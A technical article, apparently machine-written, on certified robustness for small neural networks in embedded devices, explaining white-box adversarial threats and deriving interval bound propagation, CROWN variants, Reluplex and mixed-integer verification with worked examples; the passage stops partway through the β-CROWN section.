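# Certified robustness for small neural networks: certified training and exact verification for embedded devices

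## What is being certified, and how small an embedded network is

A classifier has certified robustness on a given input if someone has proved that no change to that input, up to a stated size, alters its answer. The classifiers here are neural networks, programs that pass an input, such as an image, through layers of simple arithmetic to compute a score for each class, then answer with the highest-scoring class. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls robustness the most-studied correctness property of such networks. It helps that robustness can be written directly as a formula stating that small changes to the input leave the answer unchanged. By contrast, nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so nobody can prove that a network does it.

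Certified training shapes a network so that such proofs are easier to find, and exact verification determines, given enough time, whether a particular network has the property. Exact verification works best on small networks, so the networks in embedded devices such as doorbells, toys and machine sensors are an obvious place to try it. Proofs are also especially needed for these devices, because anyone holding one can try to extract its network.

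### The attacker who has the weights

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Albarghouthi mentions a stop sign that a vehicle's cameras miss after light vandalism. Attackers usually find such inputs by following the gradient, which measures how fast and in which direction the network's error changes as each input value changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, repeatedly moves every input value a small step in the direction that raises the error, then moves any value outside the permitted range back into it. To compute gradients directly, the attacker needs the network's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

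Attackers can often extract models from phone apps. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites Sun and colleagues' finding that 41% of machine-learning apps left their models unprotected and that models could still be extracted from 66% of the apps that protected them. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a 2026 review, describes a tool that converted 92.6% of 244 real-world TFLite models into a form that yields gradients. PGD then succeeded in 89.03% of attacks, compared with 10.23% for attacks without access to gradients.

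Research on certified robustness assumes a worst-case adversary. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, describes the standard adversary as a "white-box" one who knows the network's architecture and every parameter and may add any perturbation within a fixed bound.

### Local robustness

Let x₀ be an input whose true class is t, and let fⱼ(x) be the network's score for class j on input x. The attacker may replace x₀ by any point of the set

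B(x₀, ε) = { x : no value of x differs from the same value of x₀ by more than ε }

This set is called an ℓ∞ ball because the ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single value. It is a box centred on x₀, and ε is its radius. For images, ε is a fraction of the pixel range, so ε = 2/255 lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel at once, each up or down by at most two of the 256 levels.

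The margin against a rival class j is

mⱼ(x) = fₜ(x) − fⱼ(x)

and the network is locally robust at x₀ if

min mⱼ(x) > 0, taken over all x in B(x₀, ε) and all classes j ≠ t.

If the smallest margin in the box is positive, the true class has the highest score everywhere in the box. This guarantee is local, meaning it covers only one input and its neighbourhood, so a different photograph needs its own proof.

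Testing cannot replace the proof because there are too many possible altered pictures to try. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 values. At ε = 2/255, each value can take up to five levels, which gives as many as 5³⁰⁷² (more than 10²¹⁴⁷) altered pictures. An attack tries only a few hundred or a few thousand cleverly chosen ones.

### Why the proof survives a leak

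The formula above covers every input in the box, including those that no known method would find, so the guarantee does not depend on what an attacker knows. Knowing the weights only affects how fast an attacker can search the box. If the smallest margin is positive, any search for an adversarial input there fails, with or without gradients. The manufacturer could therefore publish the weights along with the proof without weakening the guarantee.

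Attacks on the phone models succeeded only about 10% of the time, largely because the attacker knew little about the models, and this apparent resistance collapsed once gradients became available. Adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on inputs that an attack has found, does better because the developer already assumes a white-box attacker. But the evidence for its robustness is still a list of failed attacks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, note that such networks often fall short against stronger or adaptive attacks and are hard to certify with verifiers. Li and colleagues write that a certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

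The proof applies only to one particular set of weights. If a developer retrains the network or rounds its weights to fit a chip, the new network needs a new proof. The original proof also no longer applies if an attacker changes the weights by overwriting the device's memory.

Certificates can also be probabilistic, holding with a probability such as 99.9%. The best-known technique, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of each input and takes a vote. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, point out that this requires a lot of computation for every prediction, and that the technique has fundamental limitations for ℓ∞ perturbations. Deterministic proofs look like the better fit for a battery-powered chip, because the developer computes them once, before shipping, whereas smoothing would make the chip run its network many times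 per answer.

### Verifiers

Given enough time, a complete (or exact) verifier either proves that the property holds or finds a concrete counterexample inside the box. Albarghouthi describes one method, which is to translate the network and the property into a system of constraints and solve it. The problem is NP-complete, and the running time of complete verifiers can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Users therefore set a time limit, often some minutes per input, and count an input as not certified if the verifier runs out of time.

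An incomplete verifier is faster than a complete one but can't always determine whether a network is robust. It computes a lower bound on the smallest margin instead of the margin itself. A positive bound proves that the network is robust at that input, but a negative bound is inconclusive. For example, a bound of −0.2 could come from a robust network whose true smallest margin is 0.4, or from a network with a real weakness. Most current complete verifiers split a problem into cases and apply an incomplete verifier's fast bound to each.

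An exact verifier has to split the problem into cases because of the ReLU, the operation max(0, z) that most of these networks apply to each neuron's input z. For a given x₀ and ε, the verifier first computes a range for z over the whole box. If the range is entirely positive, the neuron passes z on unchanged, and if it is entirely negative, the neuron outputs zero. Both cases are linear and need no splitting. A ReLU is unstable if the range includes both signs. For example, if z is 0.5 on the original image, a swing of 0.3 in either direction leaves the neuron stable, but a swing of 0.7 makes it unstable. With k unstable neurons, an exact verifier may face up to 2ᵏ cases. The number of unstable neurons varies between inputs and tends to rise with the radius, and certified training can lower it, so the total number of neurons gives only an upper bound on the difficulty.

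### Three accuracies

Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under every attack in a given set. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved that the network's answer is correct throughout the box. The true robust accuracy, which usually can't be computed, lies between certified and empirical robust accuracy, because verifiers may fail to prove robustness that holds and attacks may fail to find perturbations that change the answer.

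The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be wide. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retrained a network on CIFAR-10 with a published recipe for MTL-IBP, a certified training method, at ε = 2/255. Its standard accuracy was 80.04%, and its accuracy under attack was 68.76%. The incomplete verifier CROWN certified 50.09%. For nearly a fifth of the test images, the attack found no adversarial example and CROWN could not prove robustness. Complete verification can close part of this gap. For the original network from the same recipe, CROWN had certified 51.35% and a complete verifier 63.24%. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the network, the verifier and the time limit, and a low figure can result from a weak network or a weak proof method.

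### What a certificate leaves out

A proof of robustness at radius 2/255 does not establish robustness at 3/255. It also does not cover stickers, which change a few pixels by much more than the small amount the ℓ∞ box allows for each value. The vandalised stop sign is an attack of this kind, so an ℓ∞ certificate at the usual radii would not have ruled it out. Small rotations and shifts of the picture usually fall outside the box as well.

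Robustness also does not protect the model as intellectual property. Someone who has extracted a certified network can copy, sell or study it as easily as an uncertified one.

At a certified accuracy of 63.24%, more than a third of the test images have no guarantee. The network misclassifies some outright, some have adversarial examples nearby, and on others the verifier ran out of time. An attacker with the weights can run the same verifier to find out which inputs these are. A device in use also meets inputs that were not in the test set. Certified accuracy only estimates the share of these that the network will classify correctly and provably robustly, and a guarantee for any one of them requires running the verifier on that input.

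### How small is small

The annual competition for verification tools gives an idea of the network sizes researchers work with. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmarks ranging from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, is near the lower end. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs (300 neurons in total) and five outputs, for a total of 13,305 parameters. VGG-16, an image classifier from the 2010s, is at the upper end.

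For microcontrollers the natural reference is MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark suite that more than 50 organisations helped to build and that Banbury, Janapa Reddi and colleagues (2021), in *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark*, describe. It has four reference models:

- a keyword spotter of 52.5 KB
- an image classifier for CIFAR-10 of 96 KB
- an anomaly detector for machine sounds of 270 KB
- a detector of people in images of 325 KB

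The keyword spotter has 38,600 parameters, so its file takes little more than one byte per parameter. Banbury and colleagues give the anomaly detector's layer widths (640 inputs, four layers of 128, one of 8, four of 128, 640 outputs). These widths imply 265,864 parameters and 1,032 hidden neurons. The reference code runs on a development board whose chip has 2 MB of flash memory.

Most published results on certified training come from a much larger network, CNN-7. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, describes it as seven convolutional and linear layers. Kaulen and colleagues list the layers, which is enough to calculate the parameter count for CIFAR-10. A 3 × 3 convolution has 9 × (input channels) × (output channels) weights, plus one bias per output channel. A dense layer has one weight per input-output pair, plus one bias per output.

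| Layer | Output values | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 3 to 64 channels | 64 × 32 × 32 | 1,792 |
| Convolution, 64 to 64 | 64 × 32 × 32 | 36,928 |
| Convolution, 64 to 128, stride 2 | 128 × 16 × 16 | 73,856 |
| Convolution, 128 to 128 | 128 × 16 × 16 | 147,584 |
| Convolution, 128 to 128 | 128 × 16 × 16 | 147,584 |
| Dense, 32,768 to 512 | 512 | 16,777,728 |
| Dense, 512 to 10 | 10 | 5,130 |
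| Total | | 17,190,602 |

Batch normalisation, a rescaling step after each layer but the last, adds 2,048 parameters during training. The first dense layer holds 97.6% of the parameters because it connects each of the 128 × 16 × 16 = 32,768 values from the last convolution to 512 neurons. Shi and colleagues mention a dense layer with the same number of inputs in their experiments.

The next table compares the networks and adds two small ones from recent verification research. The parameter counts for those two come from *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026). Memory is the file size for the MLPerf Tiny models and one byte per parameter for the rest. The neuron counts follow from the layer sizes.

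| Network | Parameters | Hidden neurons | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (one of 45) | 13,305 | 300 | 13 KB |
| MLPerf Tiny, keywords | 38,600 | – | 52.5 KB |
| MLPerf Tiny, CIFAR-10 | under 100,000 | – | 96 KB |
| LeNet-style network for handwritten digits | 166,406 | 4,804 | 166 KB |
| MLPerf Tiny, anomalies | 265,864 | 1,032 | 270 KB |
| MLPerf Tiny, people | under 340,000 | – | 325 KB |
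| CNN5 for CIFAR-10 | 416,506 | – | 417 KB |
| CNN-7 for CIFAR-10 | 17.2 million | 229,888 | 17.2 MB |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | about 13.6 million | 138 MB |

Researchers in certified training consider CNN-7 a modest network, but it would need more than eight times the flash memory of the MLPerf Tiny microcontroller board. It would also take about 180 times the space of the benchmark's own model for the same ten classes of photographs. Even the narrow variant that Kaulen and colleagues tested, with half the channels, has about 8.5 million parameters.

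Whether a network fits on the chip depends on its number of parameters, while the number of cases an exact verifier may have to consider depends on its number of neurons, especially unstable ones. The LeNet-style network in the table has fewer parameters than the anomaly detector but more than four times as many neurons, because a convolution reuses the same few weights across the whole image.

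## Interval and linear bounds, derived and worked by hand

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower bound on the smallest margin by passing a range for every neuron from the input to the output. CROWN encloses each neuron between two straight lines instead, which usually gives a better bound at a higher cost. A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to run both by hand:

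z₁ = x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

margin = 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

The original input is (0, 0) and the radius is 1, so x₁ and x₂ can each take any value from −1 to 1.

This network is small enough that we can find the true minimum margin by checking cases. If z₁ and z₂ are both positive, the two ReLUs add up to z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, the sum is either x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, again at most 2. The smallest margin is therefore 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the network is robust at this input.

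### Interval bound propagation

An affine layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. Dense and convolutional layers both have this form. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe the box of possible inputs to a layer by its centre μ and its half-width r, each a vector with one entry per input value. The box that comes out of an affine layer has

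centre Wμ + b

half-width |W|r

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed.

We derive this by writing each input to the layer as μⱼ + dⱼ, where dⱼ lies between −rⱼ and rⱼ. The value of neuron i is its value at the centre, (Wμ + b)ᵢ, plus the sum of the terms Wᵢⱼdⱼ. Each term is at most |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ, which it reaches when |dⱼ| = rⱼ and dⱼ has the same sign as Wᵢⱼ. The inputs vary independently inside a box, so all the terms can reach their maxima together. The same argument with the signs reversed gives the minimum.

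The ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so a neuron whose input lies in [l, u] has an output in [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The same rule works for any activation function that never decreases, including tanh and the sigmoid.

The bound is valid because every step preserves containment. The first box contains every perturbed input by definition. If a box contains every possible output of one layer, the next box contains every possible output of the following layer, and so on up to the margin.

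In the example, the input box has centre (0, 0) and half-width (1, 1). Both rows of |W| are (1, 1), so z₁ and z₂ each have centre 0 and half-width 2, or range [−2, 2]. The ReLUs turn this into [0, 2]. The margin is then at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, which does not prove robustness because the bound is negative.

Reaching −1.5 would require both ReLUs to equal 2 at once, which is impossible because z₁ = 2 only at the input (1, 1) and z₂ = 2 only at (1, −1). Each range is exact for its own neuron, but combining them introduces error because separate ranges don't specify which values can occur together. Albarghouthi calls intervals "non-relational" for this reason and gives a smaller example, a network that computes −x + x. Its output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] the intervals give [−1, 1].

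The error can grow quickly with depth. Multiplying (x₁, x₂) by the example's weight matrix twice, with no ReLU in between, gives (2x₁, 2x₂), so each output lies within ±2. Interval arithmetic gives ±2 after the first multiplication and ±4 after the second. After ten multiplications, the true range is ±32 and the interval range is ±1,024. IBP drops the minus signs in each matrix separately, so contributions that cancel between layers are added instead. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be quite weak for general networks, but found that a network trained on a loss containing the bound can adapt until the bound is tight.

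Bounding the margin directly, instead of bounding each class score separately, can tighten the bound with little computation. Suppose the example's margin came from a true-class score of 2.5 + ReLU(z₁) and a rival score of 2ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂). The true-class score is at least 2.5 and the rival score is at most 6, so subtracting the ranges gives a bound of −3.5. If the verifier subtracts the formulas first, one ReLU(z₁) cancels and the bound is −1.5 again. Gowal and colleagues do this by merging the subtraction into the last layer's weights.

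An ordinary prediction, or forward pass, takes one matrix multiplication per affine layer. IBP takes two, Wμ and |W|r, so Gowal and colleagues estimate that it needs about as much computation as two forward passes. They use centres and half-widths because working directly with lower and upper ends would take four multiplications per layer.

### CROWN: two lines for each ReLU

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which bounds the margin with a linear function of the inputs, so that terms such as +x₂ and −x₂ can cancel before the verifier computes the worst case.

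Only the ReLUs need linear bounds, since everything else in the network is already linear. Suppose we have bounds l ≤ z ≤ u on a neuron's input z. A stable ReLU, with l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, is linear over that range. For an unstable one, with l < 0 < u, CROWN uses a line above the function and a line below it.

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range, (l, 0) and (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

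This upper line is valid because the graph of the ReLU bends upwards, so a straight line between two of its points lies on or above it. It is also the lowest valid upper line, because any other must be at least as high at both ends and therefore everywhere between them.

The lower line passes through the origin:

ReLU(z) ≥ αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1

For positive z, αz is at most z, and for negative z it is at most 0. There is one best upper line but no single best lower line, so the verifier has to choose α.

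### Backward substitution

With these lines the verifier works back from the margin to the input:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs plus a constant.
2. Replace each ReLU by its lower line if its weight in the sum is positive and by its upper line if its weight is negative. Both replacements can only reduce the sum, so the result is still a lower bound.
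3. Each z is an affine function of the previous layer's outputs. Insert that function and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain.

The result is a vector a and a constant c such that the margin is at least a·x + c for every x in the box. The smallest value of this linear function has a closed form:

a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

An attacker lowers a linear function the most by moving each input value the full distance ε against the sign of its coefficient. If the resulting minimum is positive, the input is certified. The current verifier α,β-CROWN applies the same test to the minimum of a linear lower bound, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains.

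In the example l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line is 2(z + 2)/4 = z/2 + 1. Both ReLUs have weight −1 in the margin, so both take the upper line:

margin ≥ 2.5 − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1) = 0.5 − (z₁ + z₂)/2 = 0.5 − x₁

The variable x₂ cancels, and the minimum is −0.5, at x₁ = 1. This bound is 1 higher than IBP's but still negative, so CROWN also fails to prove that the input is robust.

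The remaining error comes from the lines. At the input (1, 0), z₁ and z₂ both equal 1, so each ReLU outputs 1, but the upper line gives 1.5. These two excesses of 0.5 account for the full difference between CROWN's bound and the true minimum, 0.5.

### Choosing the lower line

The two-neuron margin never uses a lower line, because both weights are negative. In a deeper network the verifier needs lower and upper bounds for inner neurons too, and the choice of slope starts to matter. Suppose a second hidden layer contains a neuron with input

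z₃ = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) − 2.5

The true range of z₃ is [−2.5, −0.5]. For its lower end both ReLUs have weight +1, so both take their lower lines.

Zhang and colleagues choose the slope of the lower line that leaves the smaller area between the line and the ReLU. Slope 0 leaves a triangle of area u²/2 and slope 1 a triangle of area l²/2, so they use slope 1 when u is at least |l| and slope 0 otherwise. On normally trained networks, their method, CROWN, certified larger radii than Fast-Lin, an earlier method whose lower line is always parallel to the upper one. They took 100 test images, skipped any that the network misclassified, and searched for the largest radius that each method could certify against a randomly chosen rival class. On a four-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the average ℓ∞ radius rose from 0.00823 with Fast-Lin to 0.00997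 with CROWN. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, it rose by 26%. On a single processor thread, CROWN took 3.57 seconds per image for the MNIST network and 16.66 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 1.53 and 8.98 seconds for Fast-Lin.

The smallest area doesn't guarantee the best bound. In the example u and |l| are equal, so the rule selects slope 1, and

z₃ ≥ z₁ + z₂ − 2.5 = 2x₁ − 2.5

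which can be as low as −4.5. With slope 0 the lower end is −2.5, the exact answer, and plain intervals give −2.5 as well. Here CROWN is looser than IBP.

This also happens in full-sized networks, sometimes drastically. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, trained four-layer convolutional networks with a loss based on IBP and then verified them with both methods. Converted from their error rates, the certified accuracies are:

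| Data set | Radius | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 94.17% | 92.95% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 92.63% | 75.83% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 89.32% | 34.74% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 83.24% | 0.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 41.25% | 39.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 26.66% | 17.32% |

Lyu, Guo and colleagues, in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, traced CROWN's poor results on IBP-trained networks to its lower lines. They proved that IBP is CROWN with two horizontal lines per neuron, one at ReLU(l) and one at ReLU(u). If each of CROWN's lines is at least as close to the ReLU as the corresponding horizontal line throughout [l, u], CROWN's bound is never looser than IBP's. For an unstable neuron, the horizontal lower line is at 0, and a lower line with any positive slope drops below it for negative z. The guarantee therefore holds with slope 0 but not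 with the area rule. A poor CROWN result on such a network may thus come from the choice of slopes rather than a weakness in the network.

### Cost, and the hybrid CROWN-IBP

Each neuron's upper line and choice of lower slope depend on its range [l, u]. Full CROWN computes these ranges by treating each hidden neuron as the output and substituting back to the input, layer after layer. Computing the ranges takes up most of the computation.

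Carrying one bound back to the input takes about as many multiplications as one forward pass through the same layers. Full CROWN carries back two bounds for every hidden neuron, plus one for every margin. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the total for a network with L layers of n neurons is of the order of L × n forward passes. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks show the difference on a small scale. With five outputs there are four margins, and the layer sizes give these approximate counts:

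| Computation | Multiplications | Compared with one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 13,000 | 1 |
| IBP | 26,000 | 2 |
| CROWN-IBP | 77,000 | 6 |
| CROWN | 2.7 million | 206 |

2.7 million multiplications is still very little work for a desktop computer, so a developer who only wants to verify a network this small has no reason to avoid full CROWN. The amount of computation matters more in certified training, which repeatedly computes bounds for every training image. Memory is another limit in convolutional networks. Lyu and colleagues found that CROWN needed more than 12 GB to verify a single CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer convolutional network, because it has to store matrices linking pairs of layers. In CNN-7, the first two layers have 65,536 values each, so a full matrix between them would have 4.3 billion entries and take about 17 GB at four bytes per entry.

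CROWN-IBP, a hybrid method proposed by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, avoids most of this computation. It first runs IBP through the whole network to get a range for every hidden neuron, then uses those ranges to draw the bounding lines and makes one backward pass for the margins only. The backward pass takes about as much computation as one forward pass per margin, so the method is practical when there are few classes. It also suits convolutional layers, because graphics processors can already efficiently pass a few rows of numbers backwards through a convolution.

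With a single hidden layer, CROWN-IBP gives the same result as CROWN, since interval ranges are exact for neurons that depend directly on the input. The second layer shows the difference. Let the new margin be

1 − ReLU(z₃)

Since z₃ is never above −0.5, the true margin is 1 everywhere in the box.

IBP gives z₃ the range [−2.5, 1.5] and therefore a margin of at least 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

CROWN-IBP keeps this range and draws the upper line 1.5(z₃ + 2.5)/4 = 0.375z₃ + 0.9375. The margin is then at least 0.0625 − 0.375z₃. Continuing back with the upper lines of z₁ and z₂ gives z₃ ≤ x₁ − 0.5, so

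margin ≥ 0.0625 − 0.375(x₁ − 0.5) = 0.25 − 0.375x₁

The minimum is −0.125, which is better than IBP but not enough for a proof.

Full CROWN first computes a bound on z₃ in a separate backward pass, which gives z₃ ≤ 0.5. The new upper line ends at (0.5, 0.5), so ReLU(z₃) is at most 0.5 and the margin is at least 0.5, which proves robustness. CROWN-IBP also derives z₃ ≤ 0.5 during its backward pass, but only after it has set its upper line using the wider interval range.

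Lyu and colleagues proved that this order holds whenever all the methods use lines at least as close as the horizontal ones. CROWN's bound is then at least as good as CROWN-IBP's, which is at least as good as IBP's. They also proposed another compromise, linear bound propagation, which stores a pair of linear functions of the input for each neuron and updates them from one layer to the next, without going back to the input each time. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of layers, while CROWN's grows with the square of that number. Its bounds lie between those of IBP and CROWN under the same condition on the lines.

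### α-CROWN: optimising the slopes

The best lower slope depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron, so no fixed rule is always best. Slope 0 was right for z₃, but for ReLU(z₁) − z₁ it gives a lower bound of −2, while slope 1 gives 0, the true minimum.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, therefore treat the slopes as numbers to optimise. The method is now known as α-CROWN. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, so the verifier can search freely and stop at any point. A poor choice loosens the bound but never makes it wrong. The verifier looks for

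the maximum over all slopes α of the minimum over x in the box of a(α)·x + c(α)

The inner minimum has the closed form derived above. For the outer maximum, the verifier uses projected gradient descent, as the standard attack does, but adjusts the slopes to raise the bound and keeps each slope between 0 and 1.

For the lower end of z₃, let the two slopes be α₁ and α₂. Then

z₃ ≥ α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ − 2.5 = (α₁ + α₂)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂ − 2.5

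and the minimum over the box is −2.5 − 2 × (the larger of α₁ and α₂). Starting with both slopes at 1, the bound is −4.5. Reducing both slopes to 0 raises it to −2.5, and the verifier has recovered the exact lower end without a special rule.

In a deep network, each optimisation step also updates the ranges of inner neurons. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes the procedure as a loop that starts with ranges from IBP. Each round works through the layers in order, carrying each layer's bounds back to the input to get new ranges, and then takes a gradient step on the slopes. With no rounds and a fixed rule that sets every slope to 0 or 1, the algorithm reduces to DeepPoly, which is closely related to CROWN.

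α-CROWN has an advantage over linear programming, a standard way to minimise a linear function under linear constraints, because it can tighten the inner ranges [l, u] during optimisation. A linear program can use the upper line together with both lower limits, 0 and z, so that each unstable ReLU lies in a triangle. If the ranges stay fixed, α-CROWN's best slopes give exactly the same bound as this linear program, but tightening the ranges shrinks the triangles. In an illustration by Xu and colleagues, the linear program's bound was much tighter than α-CROWN's before optimisation, but α-CROWN's soon became the tighter of the two. Solving a new linear program with the improved ranges tightened the bound only slightly more. They estimate that the gradient method on a graphics processor is one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program.

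None of this improves the bound on the original two-neuron margin. Both of its ReLUs use upper lines, which have no slope to optimise and are already as low as they can be, so α-CROWN also returns −0.5. The linear program gives −0.5 too, since the same upper lines limit it. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the exact verifier α,β-CROWN runs α-CROWN first and splits the problem into cases if the bound is inconclusive, for example by considering z₁ ≥ 0 and z₁ < 0 separately.

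## Exact verification and what theory says about its cost

Splitting the two-neuron example into cases proves robustness where IBP and CROWN failed. The margin is 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1. CROWN's bound was −0.5 because its upper line overestimates each unstable ReLU. If we assume a sign for z₁, its ReLU becomes linear and we no longer need an upper line for it.

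Suppose first that z₁ ≤ 0. Then ReLU(z₁) is 0, and since z₂ is at most 2, the margin is at least 0.5. Now suppose that z₁ ≥ 0. The margin is 2.5 − z₁ − ReLU(z₂), and with the upper line for z₂ the bound is 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. This falls to −0.5 at the input (1, 1), so we have to split again, on the sign of z₂. That leaves three cases:

| Case | Margin | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≤ 0 | 2.5 − ReLU(z₂) | 0.5 |
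| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | 2.5 − z₁ | 0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 |

The three cases cover every input in the box, so the network is robust, and the bound equals the true minimum. Two unstable neurons allow four combinations of signs, but we needed only three cases because one bound covered both signs of z₂ when z₁ ≤ 0.

This procedure is called branch and bound. Exact verifiers for ReLU networks differ mainly in when they split and how they compute bounds for each case.

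### Reluplex: splitting as late as possible

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a formula that combines logic with arithmetic and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. To verify robustness, we have it search for an input in the box with a margin of 0 or less. If none exists, the network is robust.

The obvious way to encode a ReLU is as a choice between two linear cases. As Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, point out, the solver may then have to work through 2ⁿ combinations for n ReLUs. They saw this happen in practice, so the encoding is only useful for very small networks. Their own method, Reluplex, puts off each choice for as long as it can:

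1. Give each ReLU two variables, its input z and its output y, and ignore the link between them for now. Only linear equations and bounds remain.
2. Use the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to look for values that satisfy all of these.
3. If a pair violates y = max(0, z), change one of the two values to fit the other. This may push other variables out of range, so return to step 2.
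4. If the same pair keeps breaking (Katz and colleagues allowed five repairs), split into the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0.

If all the constraints hold at once, the solver has found a counterexample. If every branch ends in a contradiction, there is none.

Reluplex also tightens the variables' bounds as it searches, which can determine a ReLU's sign without a split. In the two-neuron network, a counterexample would need y₁ + y₂ ≥ 2.5. Neither output can exceed 2, so each must be at least 0.5. A ReLU with a positive output is active, so y₁ = z₁ and y₂ = z₂. Their sum is then 2x₁, which cannot reach 2.5 because x₁ is at most 1. This proves robustness without any splits. The bounds in the case table used only the network and the box, while this argument also uses the assumption that a counterexample exists.

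When the solver finds a contradiction, it can sometimes undo several splits at once. If it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction already follows from the first five, it can drop the last three. When Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often tightened the bounds enough to eliminate the rest. Thirty splits allow at most about a billion cases, compared with 2 × 10⁹⁰ for all 300 ReLUs.

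*Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for convolutional networks, shows that researchers still build on the method. The original implementation uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, so rounding errors accumulate. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error and reset the equations when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

### Mixed-integer programming: one binary variable per unstable ReLU

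A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. This is enough to describe a ReLU exactly. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, take an unstable neuron with input z, output y and bounds l ≤ z ≤ u, add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u·a

y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

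If a = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. If a = 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ z then gives z ≤ 0. The binary variable therefore indicates whether the neuron is active, and stable neurons don't need one.

A general-purpose solver starts by letting each a take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. Eliminating a from the last two constraints gives

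y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This is CROWN's upper line, so the relaxed problem encloses each unstable ReLU in a triangle. In the two-neuron example, the relaxed minimum is −0.5 at the input (1, 0), with both binary variables at 0.75. The solver then fixes one of them at 0 and then at 1, solves both linear programs, and branches again wherever the result is inconclusive. If it starts with z₁, it reaches the same three cases as before.

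Looser bounds l and u can force the solver to examine more cases. If the bounds on z₁ and z₂ were −10 and 10, the relaxed minimum in the example would drop from −0.5 to −8.5. In the case z₁ ≤ 0, the relaxed minimum would be −3.5 instead of 0.5, so the solver would have to split z₂ there too and examine all four cases.

Tjeng and colleagues therefore tighten the bounds before they start the main search. They first run interval arithmetic, which takes little computation. If this determines a neuron's sign, they stop, because a tighter range would change nothing. Otherwise, they solve linear programs to get tighter bounds. They also drop any rival class whose score cannot exceed some other class's score anywhere in the box. To measure the effect of accurate bounds, they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and u. On a network for MNIST digits, the average number of search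 nodes (the cases for which the solver solves a linear program) rose from about 2 to 1,279.

### β-CROWN: adding the split to the linear bound

CROWN's backward substitution is much faster than linear programming, but it minimises its final linear function over the whole input box, so it cannot use the extra condition that a split adds, such as z₁ ≤ 0.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this with a multiplier. Suppose backward substitution for another network with the same two inputs has produced this bound for the case z₁ ≤ 0:

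margin ≥ 1.5 − 2x₁ − x₂

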